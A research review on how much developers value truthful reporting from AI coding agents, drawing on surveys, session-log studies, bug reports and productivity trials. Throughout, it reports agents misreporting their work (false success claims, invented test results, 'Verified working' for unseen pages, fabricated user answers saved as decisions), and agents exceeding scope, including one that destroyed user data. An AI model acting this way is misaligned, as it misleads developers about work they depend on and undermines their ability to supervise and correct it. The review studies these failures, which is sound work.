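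A developer who uses an agent heavily without trusting its reports could still gain a lot from honest ones. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. An agent attempts it in 5 minutes, fails one time in three and always claims success. The developer spends 15 minutes checking each attempt and an hour redoing each failure, so a task takes 40 minutes on average, which saves 20 minutes even though the developer never believes the agent's reports. If an equally capable agent always reported its failures, and the developer knew this, they could skip the checks and the average would fall to 25 minutes. The first agent would have to fail only one time in twelve, instead of one in three, to save as much time through capability alone.

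## What developers say they want from a coding agent

The large surveys were mostly about the output of AI tools in general. Researchers have asked smaller groups of developers who use coding agents what goes wrong, when they step in and what they would change. False claims and unrequested changes are among the most common complaints. But when developers name the one improvement they want most, they usually ask for an agent that does the work correctly.

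*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of these surveys, conducted in August and September 2026. All 203 respondents were using coding agents, about half of them daily, and 79% used Claude Code. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn posts, referrals and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so the sample doesn't represent developers in general. The 203 responses were what remained of 583 submissions. The researchers rejected 251 because the respondents had finished implausibly fast, and five more because they came from self-declared bots or language models. Even a random sample of 203 people would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way on a figure near 50%.

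### What goes wrong, and when developers step in

Of these respondents, 41% said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. The same share said they often got over-engineered solutions, and 39% said they often got output that looked plausible but was wrong. In users' recollection, false claims of success are about as common as the other two failures. These are only impressions, though, and a developer who rarely checks an agent's work may sincerely report that false claims are rare.

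About half of the respondents (51%) had interrupted an agent because it changed more than they requested, making this the third most common reason. More had done so because it misunderstood the task (65%) or chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), and fewer because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

Wu and colleagues also asked when an agent should pause and check in with the developer. They tested 70 possible links between a reason for intervening and a desired check-in. Fourteen were statistically significant, and nine of those concerned scope. For example, 59% of those who had intervened over unrequested changes wanted the agent to check in when it departed from the original plan, compared with 34% of the others. Check-ins interrupt the developer and slow the agent down, so these answers could indicate some willingness to accept interruptions and delay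 to keep the agent within scope, although respondents could ask for several check-ins without giving anything up.

### Is an agent that misreports still worth its cost?

Most respondents (76%) agreed that agents justified their monetary cost. If the 41% figure comes from the same respondents, at least 17% of them often encountered false claims of completion and still thought agents were worth the money.

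Wu and colleagues asked developers about 12 problems with agents. For 11 of them, developers who met the problem more often tended to agree less strongly that agents were worth their cost. For plausible but incorrect output, the rank correlation was −0.261, on a scale where −1 means the two rankings are exactly reversed and 0 means no tendency in either direction. This correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the rankings.

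The discussion of this result gives no separate figure for false claims of completion and doesn't name the one exception. Since 11 of the 12 problems show the link, false claims of completion probably do too. But such a general pattern doesn't show whether developers judge an agent more harshly for a false report than for a plain mistake.

Developers who were already unhappy with agents may also remember more problems. If that fully explained the results, we would expect them to complain about supervision too. But only one of ten supervision activities showed a link between finding it more demanding and having a lower opinion of the agent's value. The survey could have missed weak links, but the results suggest that developers judge value for money more by how often an agent fails than by how tiring it is to supervise. That would weaken the case that developers value honest reporting, since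 much of its benefit is making supervision easier.

The sample also leaves out developers who had stopped using agents. If some of them stopped because of false reports, the survey understates how much such reports affect people's decisions.

### Two questions with different answers

In two open questions that can be compared directly, Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy and what one thing they would fix or add. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories, and one answer could belong to several.

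| Category | Main requests | More autonomy (175 answers) | One improvement (97 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Correct work, self-checking, changes that fit the project, memory of its context | 66% | 60% |
| Observable | Showing actions and reasons, asking rather than guessing, candid communication | 35% | 13% |
| Bounded | Permissions, approval points, security, protection of sensitive data | 34% | 11% |
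| Reversible | Rollback and other ways to limit damage | 19% | 8% |

Developers mention observability in 35% of their answers about autonomy but in only 13% of their answers about a single improvement, while reliability barely changes. Part of the drop comes from the wording, because people who can ask for only one thing mention fewer categories, an average of 0.9 per answer compared with 1.5 for autonomy. As a share of all mentions, observability falls less steeply, from 23% to 14%. Differences between the people who answered each question could also contribute, but among the 90 developers who answered both, observability still fell from 28% to 14%.

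When developers can ask for only one improvement, they mostly choose reliability. This is the closest the survey comes to making them choose between priorities, but their answers depend on what agents lack as well as on what developers value. Someone who finds an agent's reports adequate and its code poor will ask for better code, even if they would be furious to lose the reports.

The cost model may explain why developers answer differently when they consider autonomy, since honest reports matter most to users who don't check everything. Developers who imagine giving an agent more autonomy are imagining seeing less of its work. The same person could therefore want more capability from the agent they supervise today and more honesty from one they would leave alone. One respondent would give an agent broad freedom if it could not easily create "a large, silent failure".

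Both categories are mixed, so 66% and 35% are not the shares of developers who want capability and honesty. "Reliable" covers getting the work right, which is raw capability, and self-checking, which can serve capability or honesty. An agent that runs the tests may fix what fails and so complete more tasks, or it may tell the user about the failure. A developer who writes "it should test its own work" may want one or both. "Observable" includes explaining reasons and asking good questions, which an agent can do while still hiding a failure. Wu and colleagues don't count self-checking or candid communication separately, so the share who had honest reporting in mind could be well below 35% or somewhat above it.

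### Concern about agents and checks on what they do

Developers' reported habits are less cautious than their stated concerns would suggest. Wu and colleagues asked respondents how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% said they often did for at least one type. The shares for individual types ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

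Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Such approvals were more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who reported none (43%). That difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

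Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving six of the seven types without close review more often than other developers did. A user following the cost model would check more closely where an unnoticed failure does more harm.

Some of this may be sensible, since approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance saves time. Watching the agent's output and intervening when necessary, as 57% of respondents said they did, could partly replace close review of each request. The concerns were also mainly about security, and someone can worry about leaked passwords without caring much about the accuracy of the agent's summary.

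The gap between what developers ask for and what they do is more relevant to honest reporting when it involves records of the agent's actions. One respondent wanted "a persistent, reviewable action log" before granting more autonomy, and a third of the answers to that question asked for some kind of observability. But only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited agent actions. Claude Code already stores a session log, but using such logs takes time every day, and developers may find them too long or hard to read.

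Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This is self-reported, but it describes a choice to give up some assurance for speed.

Wu and colleagues also summarise two 2026 surveys of Microsoft developers by Choudhuri and colleagues. In the first, 448 developers said how much autonomy they would accept from AI in different kinds of work. They accepted less autonomy where they were responsible for the outcome and more for demanding tasks. Those with more AI experience or more tolerance for risk accepted more overall. The second survey, of 860 developers, identified 22 AI systems they wanted built.

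In their own survey, Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy people actually gave their agents. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation, while differences between activities such as testing, planning and security work explained only about 2%. Developers who accept less autonomy in principle for some kinds of work may therefore change little in practice, where habit and a tool's default settings could matter more. However, about 70% of the variation was unexplained, and some of it may come from developers each adjusting autonomy to the task in their own way.

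### What experienced developers prioritise

A year earlier, Huang and colleagues asked 99 experienced developers to name three things they cared about when developing software, and then to say which mattered most when they last used an agent. In their answers, 67 prioritised qualities of the software, especially correctness and readability. One respondent's priority was that the agent wouldn't ruin their code. Across the whole survey, 35 valued faster development.

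These developers apparently want more than speed, but we can learn little from the figures about whether they value honest reporting. The first question had just made them think about what makes software good, and truthful reporting is a quality of the agent, not the software. Their explanations of why they valued particular tools are a little more informative. They mentioned how well a tool carried out requests in 36 responses, integration with existing tools in 11, and access to state-of-the-art models in only three. Huang and colleagues do not list truthful reports among the reasons. Capability clearly mattered, but mostly as developers experienced it in their own work.

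The researchers also watched 13 developers at work, and eight said agents might do more than asked, such as creating extra files, rewriting whole sections or installing unnecessary packages. Nine of the 13, all working on tasks within their expertise, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, did not necessarily read the code but closely watched the agent's decisions and how the program behaved.

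A more honest summary would probably help these three more than the nine who read every change anyway. Huang and colleagues found a preference for control throughout the study. That preference might therefore reduce demand for honest reports among the people best able to notice dishonest ones.

These findings may not describe developers today. The study ran from August to October 2025, and its survey invited people who had been active around AI projects on GitHub. Agents have become more capable since then, and developers may now read less of the agents' output.

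### Who decides that the work is done

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) surveyed 242 people in August and September 2026, 171 of whom regularly used coding agents. Participants volunteered, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany. The survey included a question about who should decide whether the work is good enough, but none about honest reporting.

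Among the agent users, 86% thought the human should be wholly or mainly responsible for the final judgment on whether a change is ready to ship, and 73% thought the same about defining what counts as evidence that it works. But 66% would make the agent wholly or mainly responsible for writing the code and checking it with tests and similar tools. For reviewing a change for gaps and risks, 36% favoured the human, 36% the agent and 28% an equal share.

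Developers with these views want the agent to produce evidence and the human to judge it. They value a test result they can inspect much more than a bare claim that everything works, even if the claim is true. One respondent wrote in a free-text answer that the agent should "surface evidence, assumptions, and a small number of material decisions" at checkpoints. The same person named unreliability, lost context and agents that leave work half built as the main obstacles, and so wanted more capability as well as better reporting.

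Ververs and colleagues found a similar attitude in 2025 blog posts by four prominent developers. One of them, Simon Willison, warned that without tests, an agent may claim success when it hasn't tested anything, and advised developers to learn to make agents prove that their changes work. Developers who think this way may respond to a false report by improving their tests and instructions, without ever considering a different product.

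Views on responsibility could have the same effect. About 90% of the agent users agreed that a developer should be as accountable for an agent's defective code as for code they wrote themselves. Developers who feel responsible for every defect may blame an agent's false report on their own checking rather than on the product. They don't excuse the agent entirely, though, since 86% also agreed that such defects can come from AI error, human error or both.

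### Questions without a price

None of these surveys appears to have asked developers how much capability they would give up for honest reports. The questionnaires published by Huang and colleagues and by Ververs and colleagues contain no such question. Wu and colleagues describe none in their own survey or in the two Microsoft surveys.

People can ask for things that conflict when they don't have to choose between them. In a survey by Ververs and colleagues, agent users' average agreement that their tools must be highly reliable was 4.08 on a scale from 1 to 5. But 69% of them also agreed that they would take moderate risks with a tool that promised high payoffs. An average of 4.08 is possible only if more than half agreed with the first statement, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These answers don't show how they would choose between a reliable tool and a riskier one with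 a higher payoff.

Two questions in the same survey did involve a trade-off, though it concerned attention. Respondents chose between dividing the work, which would leave them free until there was a result to judge, and collaborating closely, which would take continuous attention but give them few misunderstandings and a good grasp of the result. For a familiar change that was easy to check, 34% of agent users leaned towards collaboration, compared with 78% for work on an unfamiliar part of the system where mistakes would not be obvious.

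Many developers thus say they would give more attention to the agent's work when a failure would be harder to notice, which is also when honest reports are most valuable under the cost model. But they would use that attention to understand the work themselves, which partly replaces an honest report, because a developer who has followed every step has less need to believe the agent's summary.

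## False success and overstepped scope in session logs and bug reports

Session logs show what developers objected to at the time and how closely they were watching, whereas survey respondents have to remember how often an agent misreported its work or did more than they asked. Developers often object to false reports and ignored instructions, sometimes angrily. But an objection takes only seconds to type, and many of those developers may simply want working code.

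### How Tang and colleagues found the failures

Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software repositories. Most of the sessions (14,789) came from developers who saved their chats with an agent as text files, using a tool called SpecStory, and published them on GitHub with their code. The other 5,785 came from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of logs that developers agreed to share. About 60% of the sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor, and the rest took place at the command line, in a program such as Claude Code.

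The researchers counted a failure only if the log showed the developer correcting the agent or objecting to its work. They worked in four steps:

1. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, went through each session as a whole and listed apparent failures, with quotations to support each one.
2. The same model then judged whether the quotations really supported each claim. It kept 16,118 of 29,896 episodes, or 54%.
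3. Two human experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them to be genuine.
4. GPT-5.4 labelled every episode by what went wrong, why, how much damage it did and whether anyone fixed it. On 100 episodes that people had also labelled, the model matched them 84% of the time on what went wrong, but only 64% of the time on the severity of the damage.

In about 39% of the rejected episodes, GPT-5.4 had criticised behaviour that the developer showed no sign of minding. These include roughly 2,060 cases of apparently unrequested action, more than the roughly 1,640 cases of overreach that developers did object to. Nobody confirmed that all 2,060 were unrequested, and some developers may have missed the actions or quietly undone them. Still, developers seem to tolerate a good deal of extra work, and some probably welcome it.

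### What developers objected to

| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an instruction or limit the developer had stated | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported the state of its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
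| Went beyond the request on its own initiative | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Got a command or tool call wrong | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because 30% of the episodes have more than one label. Misreporting appears in about 3,640 episodes. Even if each came from a different session, fewer than 18% of sessions would contain any misreporting.

The largest category is only partly about scope. It includes an agent that turned a minimal database change into a full migration, but also agents that kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop. Cases of overreach where the developer had stated no limit are much rarer. In one, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the format, and the developer replied that the whole presentation should be in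 landscape.

Instruction violations may also rank first because they are easy to notice. Developers can see that an agent ignored their instructions without running anything, but they have to run the tests to discover that "all tests pass" is false. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures some kinds of failure more completely than others, so their ranking can't show which failures are most common or which ones developers mind most.

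In their example of misreporting, a developer asked an agent to confirm, item by item, that a task was complete and the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error, because the database lacked a column that the feature needed.

This is a clear false claim of success, and the agent made it when directly asked for verification. In the next message, the developer reports the error but doesn't mention the agent's assurance, so we can't tell whether the developer minded being misled or only wanted the column added.

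In 28% of the misreporting episodes, the agent also broke a stated instruction, typically by claiming to have met a condition it hadn't. In nearly half of all these episodes, the reason for the misreporting was not clear from the log.

### What the failures cost

In 90.50% of the episodes, the only visible harm was the developer's extra effort and lost trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build, and only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent repeatedly changed the cloud settings for an application's user accounts, and the developer wrote that this had destroyed existing user data.

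These figures probably understate the harm, because developers had noticed every failure counted, often within a message or two. In the cost model, the most harmful failures are those that nobody notices until other work depends on them, and a log that ends before then can't show the damage. The labels for damage were also the least accurate. The researchers didn't measure lost hours either, so we can't use their results to estimate how much more time an unnoticed failure wastes than a known one.

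Only 9.33% of episodes have a resolution visible in the log. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, while in 5.52% the developer took over and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself. The last figure doesn't measure how often agents catch their own mistakes overall, because an episode was counted only if a developer objected. This excludes cases where, for example, an agent noticed a failed test and repaired the code before reporting. Some of the other episodes may also have been resolved, since developers who get what they wanted often move on without saying so.

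### A falling rate and a rising share

Developers objected less and less often between February 2025 and April 2026. The researchers' straight-line estimate implies a drop of about 12 episodes per 100 user messages over that period. Misreporting made up a growing share of the remaining episodes, but that alone does not show that agents were becoming more capable and less honest.

However, false reports can make up a larger share of developers' objections even as developers object to them less often. Suppose developers object 20 times per 100 messages, four of them over false reports, and a year later object 10 times per 100 messages, three of them over false reports. The share rises from 20% to 30%, but developers object to false reports a quarter less often.

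Misreporting makes up a larger share of episodes at the command line (27%) than in editors (20%). But command-line sessions have only 5.1 episodes of any kind per 100 user messages, compared with 13.2 in editors. Users therefore object to false reports roughly 1.4 times per 100 messages at the command line and 2.7 times in editors.

The rise in the share of misreporting may also come from a change in the mix of sessions, because command-line sessions became more common in the later months. If the share had stayed at 20% in editors and 27% at the command line, a move from editor episodes alone to an even mix would have raised the overall share from 20% to 23.5%. When Tang and colleagues looked at the two settings separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. The share of broken instructions rose significantly in both, so the evidence for that trend is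 stronger.

The falling rate of objections is similarly hard to interpret. Some of the fall may reflect the move to the command line, where developers object less per message. Better models could also explain some of it, but so could developers reviewing less of the agent's work and therefore finding less to object to.

### How closely users check

The current version of SWE-chat covers almost 18,000 sessions up to September 2026. It grew out of the release Tang and colleagues used, so the two studies aren't independent. In the Claude Code sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it finished in 45.7%. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3%.

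The researchers found pushback in nearly half of all turns, but they counted changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", along with reports of failure and demands to undo the work, so the figure doesn't measure dissatisfaction alone. They used a small language model to classify the messages, and in a check of 100 examples it correctly judged whether a message was pushback 79% of the time. If all its errors ran in the same direction, the true rate could be about 20 percentage points higher or lower.

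Tang and colleagues found only about five episodes per 100 messages at the command line, roughly a ninth of this rate. They required evidence of a failure and counted several messages about the same failure as one episode. Users may therefore steer their agents almost constantly but only occasionally object to something that clearly went wrong. Neither figure counts false reports.

Users also seem to pay particular attention to plans. Claude Code can present a plan before changing any files. That step accounts for 0.1% of all tool calls in SWE-chat, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. A user who stops the agent at this point is checking what it intends to do, and an honest report on finished work would come too late to help them.

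Users also seem to check the code before committing it. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in a commit, and users deleted about 30% beforehand. Users chose to delete that code, but they may have done so because they changed their plans or dropped an idea they were trying. The share committed was 44.3% in April, but the dataset has since grown from 205 repositories to 707, so the increase may be due more to the change in projects than to better agents.

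Users kept 65.0% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote at least 99% of the committed code, compared with 55.9% in sessions where both wrote some. Baumann and colleagues say the difference could reflect better code or less scrutiny. In an automated scan, commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 possible security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for commits with shared authorship. The projects may differ, and a single scanner rule flagged a third of all the flaws, but less scrutiny seems to be at least part of the reason users kept more code.

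Anthropic examined its own usage data in a February 2026 report on agent autonomy. According to Blockchain News, new users let Claude Code act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

More interruptions don't necessarily mean closer checking, because users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad action they could otherwise have refused. The Decoder takes the figures to mean that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

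Users appear to be giving up control for speed, which is about the closest thing to a revealed preference in these logs, but there are other possible explanations. Manual approval was the default at the time, and some users may just have been changing the settings to suit them, as Anthropic notes in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start, and more doubtful users may have left.

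Approval also concerns what the agent may do, not whether its account is true. A developer can let it run freely for an hour and then test everything it claims to have done. Clicking "approve" is also weak evidence that a developer looked closely at the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", where people stop looking closely at what they approve. This fits the survey in which 64% of developers often approved some type of action without close review.

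### Bug reports are mostly about other defects

*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,864 bugs that users had reported on GitHub in Claude Code (2,343), Codex (1,192) and Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI (329). About 67% were functional bugs, in which a core feature didn't work as it should, and 17.9% concerned usability or the interface. The most common symptoms were errors in connections to other software (18.3%), problems with the terminal (14%) and failed commands (12.7%).

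Zhang and colleagues generally don't count a model's wrong output or misunderstood instructions as a bug unless the tool fails consistently, so we can't conclude from their study that users care more about a frozen terminal than a false report. They say users rarely report these model errors, which is some evidence of what users bother to report, but they give no count. None of their five bug types is specifically for false reports, so a few false reports could be counted as functional or usability bugs.

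Bug trackers may also undercount invented results. Developers can usually give the vendor steps to reproduce a failed command, but a model that invents a test result may report the same test correctly the next day. Users may therefore see little point in filing a bug, even if they lost an afternoon to the problem. The researchers also included only closed reports, so their sample partly reflects which reports the vendors dealt with.

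The study shows that agents have many ordinary faults that also take up users' attention. For example, a user whose agent keeps losing its connection has a good reason, unrelated to honesty, to switch products.

### False claims that nobody objects to

Some failures are hard to notice even for users who try the finished program. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five coding tools and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. It finished the tests in November 2025, so they don't cover the latest agents. In one pattern, agents repeatedly suppressed errors to keep the program running when they should have shown the user the problem.

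In one example, a journal application has a button that summarizes the day's entry. The request fails, but the agent's code logs the error only to a developer console, which most users never open, and the screen shows "Generating…" indefinitely. In another version, the agent never asked for the access key the feature needed, and the user gets a ready-made text beginning "Today was a good day…" instead of a real summary.

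The false impression here comes from the program, not from the agent's account of its work, so strictly speaking it isn't misreporting. But it makes misreporting harder to catch, because someone who can't read code has to check an agent's claim by trying the program, and in these cases the program seems to work as claimed. DAPLab doesn't report how often this happened. Its researchers were looking for failures, so they probably found many that an ordinary user would have missed.

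The research lab Transluce looked for false reports in session logs without relying on user complaints. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, its researchers used a language model to compare what each agent told the user with the evidence in the log, such as command output. They counted an agent as overselling, whether or not it intended to, if a reasonable user would think the work was more complete or better tested than the evidence supported.

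The study found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. A case was severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant, such as inventing a test result, or if the consequences were serious, such as an untested change going live. Many false success claims would fall short of that. In one milder case, an agent listed a new menu link as "Verified working" although it couldn't see the page, which was behind a login. The user could check this at a glance and would have had no complaint if the link was there.

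The 1.8% isn't comparable with Tang and colleagues' results, because they included minor cases but counted only those the user objected to. Both studies used SWE-chat, so a researcher could match them session by session and count how many of the false claims drew an objection. That would help separate how often agents make false claims from how often users notice and respond.

### Missing users and the price of a complaint

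The logs also miss some of the users with the most reason to be unhappy. In SWE-chat, a session never reaches the public record if the user abandons everything the agent did. Baumann and colleagues calculated how much this could affect their success ratings, which a language model assigned on a scale from 0 to 100. Recorded sessions averaged 73.2. If 30% of all sessions had been abandoned and left out of the record, and each scored zero, the overall average would be 51.2.

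The remaining users are also unusual. SWE-chat has sessions from 589 people, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, used a June 2026 sample of 3.2 million users and 13 million sessions from GitHub Copilot alone. Developers who publish their logs may write more careful instructions than most, or be more tolerant of a new tool's faults. Few are likely to be working on a company's private code, where a false report could do more harm.

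Tang and colleagues found that after a session with at least one failure, the next session in the same repository also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any. Many developers carried on despite repeated problems, but we can't infer that they found the problems acceptable. Anyone who gave up on agents altogether had no next session to count, and those who stayed may have had no better product available.

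Even a complete record of complaints would show only that false claims are a problem for users, not whether users would give up capability to avoid them, since writing "it still doesn't work" involves no such trade. In the table, developers objected to misreporting somewhat more often than to faulty code (22.58% compared with 17.82%), but this doesn't show which bothers them more. If agents made false claims far more often than they wrote faulty code, developers could be objecting to a smaller proportion of the false claims. A developer who discovers that a fix doesn't work has usually also discovered a false report, so one message may express annoyance at both.

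A few objections do concern the report itself. In one session that Transluce describes, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a planned feature and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen questions went unanswered. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them as decisions. The user wrote back, "sorry i am really confused why i was not asked any questions", and wanted to know where the answers had come from. No code had failed at that point, so the user was objecting to a false record and not to a bug. The log doesn't show how much speed or capability they would have given up for an accurate record.

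## Productivity trials of AI coding tools

Unlike complaints in a session log, productivity trials measure how long work takes. But none of the studies described here varied how truthfully the tool reported on its work, so they don't directly measure how much users value honesty. They do show that developers can strongly want a tool that saves them no measurable time, which makes it harder to infer from their choices what they value.

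### Preferring a tool without a measured gain

Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022), in *Expectation vs. Experience*, gave 24 people, nearly all of them students, two short programming tasks each. Participants did one with GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as the user typed, and the other with IntelliSense, an ordinary completion tool that suggests one word or symbol at a time. Completed tasks took about a minute less on average with Copilot, but participants failed five tasks with Copilot and two with IntelliSense. Neither difference was statistically significant.

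Even so, 19 of the 24 participants preferred Copilot. Only 10 felt more confident about its code than about IntelliSense's suggestions, so at least nine preferred Copilot without having more confidence in its code. Participants liked having a starting point and not having to search online. They answered the questionnaire after less than an hour of use, but their answers show that people may like a tool for reasons other than speed or reliability.

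METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran a more realistic trial in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Developers who were allowed to use AI could still work without it whenever they thought it wouldn't help.

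Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. At those rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, but the developer would believe it had taken 48.

The 19% slowdown is out of date, because agents have improved a great deal since early 2025. The developers also knew their projects so well that an AI tool had less to add, and Becker and colleagues warn against applying the figure to other settings. The gap between perceived and measured time may last longer, because it depends on people's judgment as well as the tool, though a trial with today's agents could find a smaller gap.

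The researchers also recorded developers' screens, which gave a rare measurement of the time spent checking AI output. In 44 recordings of tasks where AI was available, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and another 4% waiting for it. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

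Even if perfectly truthful reports had removed all of that 9%, tasks would still have taken about 8% longer than without AI, so honesty alone would not have made the tool worth using for speed. The real saving could have been smaller, since a truthful report doesn't clean up bad code. It could also have been larger, because an honest agent might have prevented other delays. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and doing the work by hand. An agent that admitted early on that it was stuck could have saved most of that hour.

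Although the study measured a slowdown when developers used AI, 69% of them kept using Cursor afterwards. Becker and colleagues consider whether they were trading speed for ease, but the comments were mixed, with one developer saying that working with AI felt like less effort and another noticing no difference. The developers also believed that they were working faster, so we can't conclude that they knowingly gave up speed. Becker and colleagues doubt that this mistaken belief fully explains why so many continued. Some developers may have kept using Cursor mainly for unfamiliar work, where they had found AI more helpful.

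This complicates the model in which users pick the agent that loses them fewer hours, because these developers misjudged whether the tool saved them any time at all. A false success claim might even make an agent feel faster, because the user crosses the task off after five minutes and the two hours of repair a week later feel like a separate job. None of these studies tested this, but if it happens often, users will tend to favour agents partly because of the false reports that waste their time.

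### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Trial and participants | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
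| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but it bases this mainly on what participants said in conversation. It considers the trial's estimates unreliable.

The most important problem is that more developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The results therefore left out the people who expected most from it. Among those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

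This kind of selection can hide a large effect. A developer might have ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. AI makes no difference to eight of them but cuts the other two to an hour each, which reduces the total from 40 hours to 34, or by 15%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no effect.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some developers regardless of how they felt about AI. Some developers ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

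The developers who refused to take part turned down an offer of $50 an hour for work on projects they could choose themselves. Refusing meant giving up money, unlike answering a survey question, so it is some evidence of revealed preference and points to strong demand for AI tools. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

A developer who compares using an agent to taking an Uber could mean that it's faster, that it's less tiring, or that they no longer remember how to work without it. Developers' refusals to go back to working by hand are just as hard to interpret, because the choice was between the whole tool and no tool. A developer might refuse whether they would give up a tenth of an agent's capability for truthful reports or none of it.

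Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, about AI's effect on their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. Both estimates can be true if people use AI for tasks that otherwise wouldn't have been worth doing. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive display of their data that would once have taken far longer but doesn't matter much to the project.

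METR suspects that even the figures for value are too high. Its own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

The median survey respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access to AI for a month. METR calls this weak evidence. It had to use a language model to estimate people's salaries, some respondents offered more than their entire estimated pay, and nobody lost any money or access. Employees also don't capture most of the value of their work, so their answers could understate what the tools are worth to an employer. Like the refusals, the 29% reflects everything the tools do, so it doesn't measure how much respondents value honesty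 in particular.

METR also asked respondents how they reviewed AI output, and whether an AI tool had ever taken a harmful action and tried to hide the evidence. It hadn't analysed those answers when it published the results. Analysing them could show whether people who had experienced concealment would pay less to keep their tools. A difference would be weak evidence because the salary answers are noisy, but it would link one kind of dishonesty to the amount users would pay for a tool.

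### More output and less human review

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined trials at three large companies (Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer), with 4,867 developers in total. In 2022 and 2023, the companies gave randomly chosen developers earlier access to GitHub Copilot. Developers who used it completed about 26% more tasks a week, counted in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%, and only Microsoft had a statistically significant increase by itself.

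Copilot was still only a completion tool, so it could suggest bad code but couldn't falsely claim to have tested it. The 26% figure therefore measures the value of capability in a tool that didn't report on its own work.

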